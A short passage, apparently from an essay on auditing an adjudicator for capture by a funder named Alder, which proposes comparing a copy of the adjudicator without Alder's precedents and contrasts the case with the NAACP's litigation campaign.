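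That could be capture, or Alder may have supplied the best evidence about what training costs. If the second explanation is right, giving the copy that evidence without the rulings should bring the figure back up. The audit also depends on knowing which disputes Alder paid for, which is another reason to require disclosure of funding.

The same audit would have flagged the NAACP's campaign, because without its cases a court that relied on the record would have been left with *Plessy*. To tell the two campaigns apart, the overseers again need the copy of the adjudicator without precedents. Alder's rulings have moved the adjudicator away from its own reading of the rules if that copy orders payment in about 80 of the 200 disputes, and closer to it if the copy orders payment in about 120.
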